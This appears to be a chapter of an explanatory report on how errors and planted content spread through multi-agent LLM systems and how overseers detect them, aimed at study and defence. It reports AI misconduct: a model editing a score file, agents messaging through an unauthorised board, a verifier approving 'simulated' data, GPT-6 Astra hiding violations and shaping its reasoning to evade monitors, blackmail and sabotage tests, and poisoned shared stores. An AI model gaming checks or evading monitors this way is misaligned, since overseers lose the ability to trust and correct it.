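Suppose each agent passes on 60% of any change in what it reads. Agent A reads a false entry. In a chain from A to B to D, the change in D's answer is 0.6³, or 22% of the original. If A instead writes to a shared store that B, C and D all read, and D also reads what B and C write, three routes lead to D:

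| Route | Contribution to D's answer |
|---|---|
| A → D | 0.6² = 0.36 |
| A → B → D | 0.6³ = 0.216 |
| A → C → D | 0.6³ = 0.216 |
| Total | 0.79 |

Each agent weakens the error, but the three routes together carry 79% of it to D. This calculation simply adds the effects, and real agents may not combine them that way. An agent might treat three similar messages as stronger evidence, or notice that they share a source.

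The method ranked the test conditions well. The correlation between predicted and measured rankings was 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a model that ignored the steps in between. It predicted the size of the changes less well, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, only slightly better than the simpler model's 0.25 to 0.26. A designer could use it to compare two layouts, but not to predict how much a particular error will reduce accuracy.

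### Lost, incomplete and altered messages

An entry can also be correct when an agent writes it and wrong by the time another agent reads it. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced faults of this kind. Their experiments cover more than 29,000 runs with three models and 100 tasks, including shopping on simulated websites and repairing software.

They compared three types of team:

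- In the sequential team, a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reports to an agent that makes the decision.
- The flat team has the same chain, but the worker also sends its evidence straight to the deciding agent.
- In the hierarchical team, a supervisor delegates the work and receives the evidence.

With faults present, the flat team succeeded in 53.0% of runs, compared with 3.3% for the sequential team and 3.2% for the hierarchical one. The flat team's advantage depends on where the fault occurs.

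| Fault | Flat team's advantage over the sequential team |
|---|---|
| The worker's instructions go missing | Within 0.5 points |
| A result from a tool or website goes missing | Within 0.7 points |
| The worker's evidence goes missing on its way to the verifier | 66.5 points |
| The worker's evidence arrives altered | 42.3 points |

The second route protected the team by providing a second, undamaged copy of the evidence. This route leaves the worker after the worker has produced the evidence, so it helps only with faults that occur later on the first route. Five of the six kinds of fault in the main experiment occurred there. With more faults at earlier stages, the overall gap would have been much smaller.

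This also helps to reconcile the result with an earlier study that favours hierarchies. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made some agents give wrong responses. The hierarchical teams lost 5.5% of their performance, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% for two other structures. In their hierarchy, the two agents below the leader exchange messages, so they can notice each other's mistakes. Zhou and colleagues' hierarchy has one worker and one route for its evidence. The two hierarchies therefore have different chances of catching an error, and the two studies also introduced different faults.

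Agents can sometimes replace missing information by looking again. The researchers examined 110 runs of tasks in a simulated website's administration pages, in which a result had gone missing while the worker was still browsing. In 82 of these runs the worker later received another table of data, and 74 of those succeeded. The 28 runs without a later table all failed. No worker in the comparison looked again after it had finished browsing and handed over its evidence, so a fault at that stage made the run fail unless a second route existed.

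Many faults gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong. Of 8,335 failed runs with complete records, 20.7% continued normally after the fault and failed later. The proportion depended strongly on what had happened to the message:

| Fault | Failures with no immediate signal |
|---|---|
| Part of the evidence is missing, but the message is readable | 76.2% |
| The evidence is altered | 26.3% |
| An old message arrives in place of the new one | 10.0% |
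| The evidence never arrives or comes too late | 0% |

An incomplete message lets the work continue, unlike a missing one, which interrupts it. Some of these failures are less serious than they sound, because certain tasks counted as successful only if the required evidence arrived. In one published example, the team gave the expected answer but was marked as failing because three evidence fields were missing.

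Adding a second route does little to prevent silent faults. The sequential team failed silently in 17.6% of runs and the flat team in 16.6%. Because the flat team had far fewer failures of other kinds, silent ones made up about half of its total. A designer who adds routes but monitors only for crashes and timeouts would miss these silent failures.

Zhou and colleagues also tested two kinds of protection on a smaller set of faults. One resends missing messages and suppresses duplicates, but doesn't correct message content. The other checks the evidence and fetches it again if something is missing or inconsistent, but doesn't recover a message that never arrived. Of 106 failures without protection, the first repaired 68% and the second repaired the other 32%, with no overlap.

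Fetching evidence again works only if the new copy avoids the fault. With both protections in place, the sequential team recovered in all 18 runs when only the original delivery was corrupted, but in none when the same fault also affected the replacement. Asking another team member to repeat a corrupted entry also reproduces the error, so the checker has to return to the log or the database.

These tests cover faults between agents. In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) test three team architectures with a broader list of 15 fault types, including communication faults. Changing the language model did little to fix communication faults, because even a better model can't use evidence it never received. In a matched comparison, Zhou and colleagues found that changing the model rescued at most 4.5% of failed runs, while changing to the flat team rescued 19% to 27%.

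### Corrections that nobody uses

A shared store may contain both an error and the evidence against it. Hearsay-II relied on this when it kept the phrase ARE ANY beside the higher-rated but false ARE REDDY. A global workspace that discards losing bids is more vulnerable to errors, because it may have discarded the correction.

Even when a system keeps the evidence of an error, its agents may not act on it. In 68 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run ended. Agents acted on it in only 7. In 41 runs, an agent received the evidence but never mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on as before. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

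All 95 runs had failed, so these figures overstate how often agents ignore corrections in general. A run in which an agent noticed the evidence and fixed the error would probably have succeeded, and so would not be in the sample. The annotations also came from a language model, and no human checked its consistency. Still, the figures show that many of these failures did not result from missing information.

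The errors usually entered early. In the larger of the two collections of runs, the typical error first appeared 18% of the way through, so the system could build on it for most of the run. In 74 of the 95 runs, agents kept the wrong information and used it again.

Noticing a problem rarely led to fixing it. An agent, tool or verifier flagged a deviation in 29 runs, and agents retried or changed their plans in 34. None of these responses fully removed the wrong information, though four removed part of it. Typically, the agents chose a different next step but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so they soon got stuck again.

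In the server example, this would mean cancelling a failed network repair but leaving "the network link is faulty" on the board. The next plan would probably start from the same false entry. When a contradiction appears, the controller should therefore mark the disputed entry so that no module can build on it, and assign a module to resolve the dispute.

That module needs its own evidence. A checker that reads only the finished entry can confirm that it is clear and plausible, but can't discover that the connection counter is broken. According to Wang and colleagues' annotations, an independent judge who read the unused evidence could have caught 74% of the failures. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, adding an inspector to review and correct messages, and also letting agents challenge each other, recovered up to 96.4% of the errors made by faulty agents. That is their best reported result,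 so a designer shouldn't expect it on every task.

### Planted entries

The errors described so far were accidents, but someone can also plant false or harmful content in a shared store or in a document that its modules read. This content spreads in the same way, and it may be written so that modules are likely to accept it. PatchBoard's format checks help little, because a false claim can have every required field.

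*Terrarium* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) presents a testbed for studying such attacks on blackboards. In one of its three scenarios, agents schedule meetings for people whose preferences are private. The agents' shared goal has a numerical score, so researchers can measure how much an attack damages the schedule. The testbed includes four attacks, with aims such as worsening the joint decision, stealing private data, or disrupting coordination.

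The blackboards make the spread easier to study because they keep the agents' messages in one place. Agents in this version can add entries but not erase them, so a planted entry remains readable and a correction can only appear beside it. This preserves the evidence for an investigator, but the agents need another way to tell that an entry is no longer valid.

Terrarium can also use several blackboards and limit who reads each one. If 20 agents share one board, a planted entry reaches 19 others. If they are split into five separate boards of four, it reaches three. An agent that belongs to two boards can still carry the entry from one to the other, so dividing the agents slows the spread but does not stop it. The division also keeps useful findings from agents that might have needed them.

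Planted content can also pass from one agent to the next. Nakamura and colleagues cite earlier research in which an attack that compromised a single agent could spread to all the others. Agents that had no contact with the attacker or the original document can thus receive the content from another agent they normally trust.

A provenance label helps if it survives each handoff. An entry from an outside web page should still carry the label "outside source" after three agents have summarised it. The system can then let the entry inform a diagnosis but not authorise an action, such as deleting records or sending data elsewhere. The label doesn't show whether the content is true, because an outside page may be right and an attacker may have altered an internal document.

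Private answers protect the vote only if the modules use separate sources. If all five have read the same planted document, they can agree on a false answer without seeing each other's work. For an important decision, at least one checker should use a source that the author of the suspect entry could not have changed.

### Repairing what depended on the error

After finding a wrong entry, the system has to determine how much of the later work to redo. Restarting everything discards correct results and may repeat the mistake. Correcting only the original entry leaves the conclusions based on it unchanged, as with the 80% probability in the double-counting example.

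Returning to an earlier saved state is often not enough either. Wang and colleagues' annotator judged that it would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule for when to stop, so the system would have restored the fault too.

Provenance allows a narrower repair. Suppose the false entry says that the network link is faulty. One module used it to propose replacing a router, and another used it to explain why some orders are missing. The system suspends the proposal and the explanation, then checks whether either has other support. The change tracker's finding about the 14:02 release doesn't depend on the network claim, so it stays.

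The agent with the most visible problem may not be the one that caused it. Yu and colleagues therefore measure how much each agent's work has declined and subtract the part that its sources can explain. In a test with one deliberately disabled agent, this method identified the right agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for a method that ignored the sources. In a separate test, they disabled agents' functions and could restore the instructions of only one agent. When they used the method to choose that agent, accuracy rose from 17% to 31%, close to the 32% of undamaged teams.

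Sun, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Dittany*, built a system that repairs a team's work while it runs. Dittany first uses a language model to list what the user requires and which result each step should contribute. It records these in a graph, with links from each result to the steps that use it. Every result has conditions it must meet before later steps may rely on it. When a check fails, Dittany chooses between two kinds of repair:

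1. If the failed step already had the right inputs, Dittany repeats or corrects that step.
2. If an input is missing or the remaining plan is unsuitable, it adds or revises steps in the graph.

In both cases it keeps results that still meet their conditions, and checks the repaired result before anything else uses it.

The researchers illustrate this with a trip for five people and a budget of $3,000. One agent finds accommodation for $2,880 and transport for $720. Both prices are correct, but together they exceed the budget by $600. Asking the last agent to try again doesn't help, because no known accommodation both suits the family and costs less than the $2,280 left after transport. Dittany keeps the route and the transport and adds a new search for accommodation. No entry is false, so a checker that examined them one at a time would have found nothing wrong.

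Sun and colleagues tested Dittany on 9,000 tasks with 30 applications. It completed 84.8% of them correctly, compared with 58.0% without repair. Reflexion, which has agents criticise and revise their own work, was the best of four other recovery methods, at 63.5%. A method that returns to an earlier state and tries again barely helped, at 58.2%. The other two scored 48.4% and 50.4%, worse than no repair, so an intervention can also damage work that was going well.

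Dittany used an estimated 17.9% more tokens than the applications did without repair. But it completed many more tasks, so it used fewer tokens per correct result, about 49,000 compared with 61,000. The researchers also found that combining both kinds of repair was more accurate and used fewer tokens than always revising the graph.

Dittany's main limit is its checks. It detected 79.2% of the failures, and 11.7% of its alarms were false. A language model writes many of the conditions from the user's request. If those conditions misstate the request, later checks may approve the wrong result and leave a complete, orderly record supporting it.

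Repairing an error also requires access to every place it has reached. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) points out that an organisation can control the whole system only when it governs all the agents. If the shop's agents have already sent the false network report to a supplier's agents, the engineer can correct the report and everything that depends on it on her own board, but she can't search the supplier's store for copies. She needs a record of which entries left the company and an agreement that the supplier will withdraw them when notified.

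## What an overseer can see and what stays hidden

The engineer can withdraw a false entry only if she notices it. A shared workspace makes this easier because the modules coordinate entirely through one place she can read, whereas in a fully linked team of 20 agents she would have to watch 190 channels. But the workspace is small by design, and most of the modules' work stays hidden from her because it never enters the workspace.

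Suppose 20 modules each make one bid per cycle for 50 cycles, and the system broadcasts one bid per cycle. A log of the broadcasts then contains 50 of the 1,000 bids, or 5%. At 200 tokens per bid, the log has about 10,000 tokens, which an overseer can read in half an hour. Reading all the bids would take about ten hours.

### What a log can lack

The losing bids are only one of the things a log of broadcasts can leave out.

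| Missing item | How it goes missing | What the engineer can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Losing bids | The system broadcasts only the winners | Whether a module had already reported the faulty release |
| Reasons for scores | The controller stores a number without an explanation | Whether a score of 0.8 reflected evidence or confident wording |
| Deleted entries | An agent such as LbMAS's cleaner removes messages it considers useless | Whether anyone had suggested a network fault |
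| Private discussions | Agents that disagree settle the matter elsewhere, as in LbMAS | Which agent gave way, and why |
| Text behind a summary | A summary replaces the original entries | Whether a finding was once marked "unverified" |
| The writing of the answer | A separate module words the final answer | Whether the answer matches the winning entry |

The most important warning can be in a losing bid. In Bholani's example of the suspicious refund, the risk detector lost to the tool monitor by 0.04, so a log of only the winning bids would show a payment service failing but not the risk.

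The case in the last row of the table has misled researchers too. Who&When is a dataset of failed runs, each labeled with the agent at fault. Wang and colleagues examined 58 runs from it of Magentic-One, a team of five agents. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter rejected a call from the managing agent and the system crashed. The script that ran the experiment then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Of 25 such runs, 4 were labeled as the managing agent's fault and 21 as another agent's, usually the one that browses the web.

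A log also covers only the channels its designer knows about. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI test had communicated through an unauthorised message board.

### Whether the text reflects the computation

Even a complete log contains only what the agents wrote. An agent might post that the release caused the failure "because connections rose afterwards", when it really got the idea from another agent's message. A chain of thought is faithful if it describes what led to the answer, and monitorable if a reader can use it to detect a particular kind of behaviour. An incomplete explanation can still be monitorable if it mentions the fact the overseer needs.

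OpenAI measures monitorability with a set of tests that Guan and colleagues published in 2025. A model performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. In some tests, the researchers add a hint to the task and the monitor judges whether the hint influenced the answer. In others, the monitor identifies the steps the model took or judges whether the model cheated on a coding task. The score is the share of real cases the monitor detects multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that detects 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0.

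When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it said the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) breaks down the monitoring result by what the monitor could read.

| The monitor reads | Astra's score compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
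|---|---|
| Only the chain of thought | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap for long chains |
| Only actions and outputs | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the drop in the first row occurs because Astra's chains of thought are shorter, and more of them are empty or nearly so. But length does not explain all of the drop. In a test with health questions, adding a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chain of thought seemed independent of the opinion. The gap in this test persisted when OpenAI compared chains of equal length.

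The better score in the second row is partly misleading. In one test, Astra scored higher than Sol because it hid a violation less skilfully. OpenAI notes that Astra was no less intent on hiding it.

OpenAI also tested how well each model can control its chain of thought when told, for example, to write it only in lowercase letters. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. Text that a model can shape freely is weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer. In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except the question. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly, naming a government official.

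That question required only a recalled fact. For tasks that need step-by-step reasoning, OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the necessary steps inside unrelated text, so an overseer should still have something to read. But the range of tasks that need no written reasoning is growing. The system card cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggesting that the length of task Astra can do without a chain of thought may have grown about tenfold.

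OpenAI offers two reasons for reassurance. Most of the evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes from tests in which it was instructed to try, and Astra respected safety restrictions more often than Sol did. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. The second reason therefore also relies on a monitor, and if Astra is harder to monitor, some of the difference could be misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

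The cause of Astra's greater control over its chain of thought is unknown. OpenAI found that this control increased during reinforcement learning and is fairly confident that neither direct grading of the chain of thought nor a change in architecture caused it.

Architecture could still matter for later models. Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times before writing a token. A late layer's output can therefore return to the early layers without the model first writing it as text. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies might extend the technique until nobody can read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability.

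### Agents that exchange vectors instead of text

A team of agents can also send each other their internal states instead of text, which leaves no written record of their exchanges. The sender then doesn't have to generate a message token by token, and the receiver doesn't have to process it from the beginning to rebuild states much like those the sender had already computed.

Many systems pass information between agents through the key-value cache. As a transformer processes text, it stores two vectors for every token at every layer, a key and a value, and uses them to produce later tokens. *KVMARK* (2026) describes a system called LatentMAS, in which the sender passes on its whole cache and the receiver continues as if it had computed the contents itself. Both agents must normally use the same model, because the stored vectors would not work correctly in a different model's layers. *Agent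 Primitives* (2026) restricts its experiments to teams that share a model for this reason.

*See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) removes this restriction by training a translator between the caches of different models. In one of its two settings, exchanging caches gave better results than exchanging text in 33 of 36 combinations of tasks and Qwen3 models. In another test, two agents each read a different document, and a third agent that combined their caches answered more accurately than an agent that read all the documents itself.

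Exchanging caches saves computation but requires sending more data. If a model has 32 layers and stores 1,024 numbers for each key and each value, a single token takes 65,536 numbers. A 200-token message takes about 13 million, while the same message as text takes roughly a kilobyte. Researchers have therefore tried to shrink the caches. One method described in *KVMARK* keeps only 10–20% of the token positions, and *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) proposes sending a single layer.

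An engineer could store these numbers but couldn't read them. Her log would show that the change tracker sent something to the log reader at 14:09, but not whether it concerned the release. She also couldn't check the message for false claims against the database, as she could if it were text.

*Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey, counts 18 main methods of exchanging vectors. According to *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026), most of the research aims to make teams more capable or efficient. That paper studies what happens when some agents are malicious. Some designs send text alongside the vectors to keep more control, but the text helps an overseer only if it matches the vectors, just as a chain of thought helps only if it matches the model's actual reasoning. *KVMARK* adds a watermark designed to break if anyone alters the cache in transit. An intact watermark is evidence that the message arrived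 unchanged, but it doesn't show what the message means.

Even when an engineer can't read a message, she can still test what it caused. If she has saved the caches and the exact version of the model, she can repeat a failed run with that message swapped for another, as He and Wu did with their small networks.

### Finding the agent and the step at fault

After a failure, an overseer has to work backwards through the log. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested how well language models can do this. They built the Who&When dataset from 184 failures by 127 teams of agents. For each failure, human experts identified the agent responsible and its decisive error, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success.

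Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labeling the failures, about 27 minutes per failure, and each was unsure about 15–30% of their labels.

The language models were much worse at finding the right step than at finding the right agent. The best method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases, and a different method found the right step in 14.2%. Random guessing would have scored about 21% for agents and 12% for steps, so the models were hardly better than chance at finding the step. For logs of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy on steps fell to nearly zero.

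These results are mostly for GPT-4o, now an old model, but OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek R1, stronger reasoning models of the time, did not reliably improve them. The method in *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) later raised step-level accuracy on the longer runs from 7.0% to 18.2%. The simpler methods had often blamed the agent whose output showed the problem instead of the agent that caused it.

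Zhang and colleagues' methods gave weak results on single failures, but across many failures, all of them correctly identified which Magentic-One agent made the most decisive errors. A designer could use them to decide which agent to improve first.

Failures are hard to attribute partly because the logs are incomplete. The Who&When logs record what each agent wrote but not what it read. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that this makes at least 21% of the failures in Who&When impossible to attribute reliably. They collected 220 new failures with fuller records, including the agents' inputs, their instructions and the design of the system. They then removed parts of these records to measure the effect on attribution.

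| Record available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| Without the system's design and the agents' setup | 57% | 23% |
| Without the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Without either | 54% | 17% |

A module's inputs are the most useful information for finding the faulty step. If the resource monitor wrongly reports that memory is normal, the engineer can use its inputs to tell whether it misread the data or received the wrong data. But even with everything available, the method identified the correct step only 30.3% of the time. Letting it rerun the system from a suspected step raised its accuracy only to 33.3%.

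### When no single step is to blame

Some failures have no single decisive step. For example, a failure might occur only if the change tracker blames the wrong release and the verifier approves the claim without checking. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) shows how testing one step at a time can mislead in such cases. If the engineer corrects one mistake and leaves the other in place, the failure disappears, so each step seems fully responsible. If she instead lets the other agent redo its step in each test, that agent may get it right anyway, and then neither step seems to matter.

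In other failures, the agent stops too early. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied agents that serve simulated airline and shop customers. They replayed 596 failed runs to look for a step after which success was impossible, and found such a step in only 66 of them. In most of the others, the agent stopped while it could still have finished the job. By convention, the label for such a failure goes near the end of the run.

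This convention can make a method look better than it is. Across the data that Naagarajan and Streif tested, a rule that always named the last step, regardless of content, was right 67–96% of the time. For failures where replay confirmed the decisive step, the rule's accuracy was close to chance. They therefore recommend reporting how much a method improves on the best rule that ignores content.

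Newer datasets try to establish the cause of failure more firmly. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failed runs. Researchers made each one by inserting one error into a successful run, and kept it only if the run then failed. The cause of these failures is known, but inserted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses no labels. A model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action. The researchers restore the system to the moment before that step, carry out the new action and let the original agent continue. They do this five times, then subtract the success rate of five reruns with the original action from the success rate with the new one, so that the model gets no credit for lucky second attempts.

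One study tested 13 recent models on 62 failures in a simulated retailer's back office, in runs averaging 66 steps. The best result was a gain of 51.3 percentage points, and there were 5 failures that no model could repair. Current models can therefore often find a point where one action saves the run, though the original cause may lie elsewhere. The runs came from single agents, so the result may not apply to teams.

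Explaining a failure and preventing one were different skills. In a second test, five models watched runs live and could replace one action before it became irreversible, without knowing whether the run would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol, among the best at explaining failures, was the weakest of the five, scoring 14.5 points lower than it had with hindsight on the same runs. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open model, was one of the best two. A company that chooses its overseer by how well it explains old failures could therefore end up with one that is poor at preventing new ones.

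### Looking inside the model

If the text is unreliable, an overseer can examine a model's internal states instead. Naagarajan and Streif recorded these states just before each action and measured how much they differed from the states in successful runs. They report the chance that a failed run looks more suspicious than a successful one. Guessing would give 50%.

| What the monitor uses | Chance of ranking the failed run as more suspicious |
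|---|---|
| Internal states | 79% |
| Length of the transcript | 64% |
| Meaning of the transcript's text | 55% |
| A language model's judgement of the transcript | 43% |

The language model classified 99% of the runs as failures. It had little evidence to use, since a successful run and an abandoned one can end in the same polite message. But internal states were also much less informative when no tool had reported an error, and the figure fell to 62% for those runs.

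The Jacobian lens provides more detail than a measure of distance from normal, which doesn't explain what went wrong. The lens lists words that a model's internal state makes it more likely to say. Anthropic used it to audit Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a staged scenario where the model, working as an email assistant, discovers that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything.

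Sonnet 4.5 never tried to blackmail the executive in this test, but it sometimes did when the researchers suppressed the patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional". Its good behaviour apparently depended in part on a suspicion that it was being tested, which its written output did not reveal. This is also a reason for caution about OpenAI's figures on Astra. Astra's chain of thought showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of simulated coding tasks, but the true figure is higher if Astra can notice a test without writing about it.

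In an audit before its release, Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. Anthropic also examined a model it had trained to write subtly sabotaged code. On ordinary coding requests, where the model's output could look unremarkable, the lens showed "secretly" and "fraud". It showed nothing similar in an unmodified model.

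The second case adds less than the first and third, because an overseer could already see the edited score file. The lens mainly added a clue about intent, and that clue is ambiguous: "fraud" could become active because a model is planning fraud or because it has recognised fraud in what it reads. We also can't tell from individual cases how often the lens would miss a harmful plan or raise a false alarm.

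Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as an approximate and incomplete picture of the workspace. It misses concepts that take more than one token, as well as routine processing that may affect what the model does. To use the lens, an overseer also needs access to the model's internal numbers, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have.

### Which safeguards have been tested

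Saving what each agent read is the best-tested way to improve a log. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, removing only the inputs lowered accuracy on steps from 30% to 19%. A system that already stores every message needs little extra work to do this, because it only has to record which messages it showed each agent.

OpenAI's tests support giving monitors both the agents' reasoning and their actions. On ordinary tasks, monitors that could read the chain of thought did much better than those that saw only actions. But when OpenAI told models to sabotage a task secretly, monitors that also saw the actions caught far more sabotage than those that read only the chain of thought. A sensitive monitor that read everything caught almost all of it. OpenAI's regular monitoring system, which pages a person only for sufficiently urgent alerts, sometimes failed to give sabotage the highest priority.

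False alarms limit any such monitor when failures are rare. Suppose one catches 60% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of successful runs. In 1,000 runs with 20 failures, it would raise 12 correct alarms and 98 false ones. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend using their monitor to decide which runs a person should review first, not to replace the review.

The system can add records to an append-only log but never change or delete them. A cleaner can then remove an entry from the agents' view while the engineer keeps the original, and a summary can link to the text it replaced. Terrarium's blackboards and PatchBoard's record of edits work roughly this way. Their published experiments measured attacks, faults and task success, but not how much such a log helps a person find a fault.

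A separate scorer would rate bids it did not write and add the reasons for its scores, which the log otherwise lacks. The evidence for separate reviewers is mixed. Inspectors that checked messages during the work repaired many errors in Huang and colleagues' experiments, but the language model that judged finished customer-service transcripts did no better than guessing. The scorer's written reasons may also differ from what actually determined the score. An engineer can test a reason by removing the evidence it cites and checking whether the score changes.

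No one appears to have tested whether recording losing bids helps oversight. A log of 1,000 bids of 200 tokens takes up only about a megabyte, but few people would read it all. Suppose the engineer reads the 50 broadcasts and a random 50 of the 950 losing bids. She has about a 5% chance of seeing a warning that appears in only one losing bid, and about a 66% chance if a module repeats it in 20 cycles. Sorting the losing bids would work better than sampling them at random. A program could list those that lost narrowly or kept returning first, so the refund warning that lost by 0.04 would be among the first she read.
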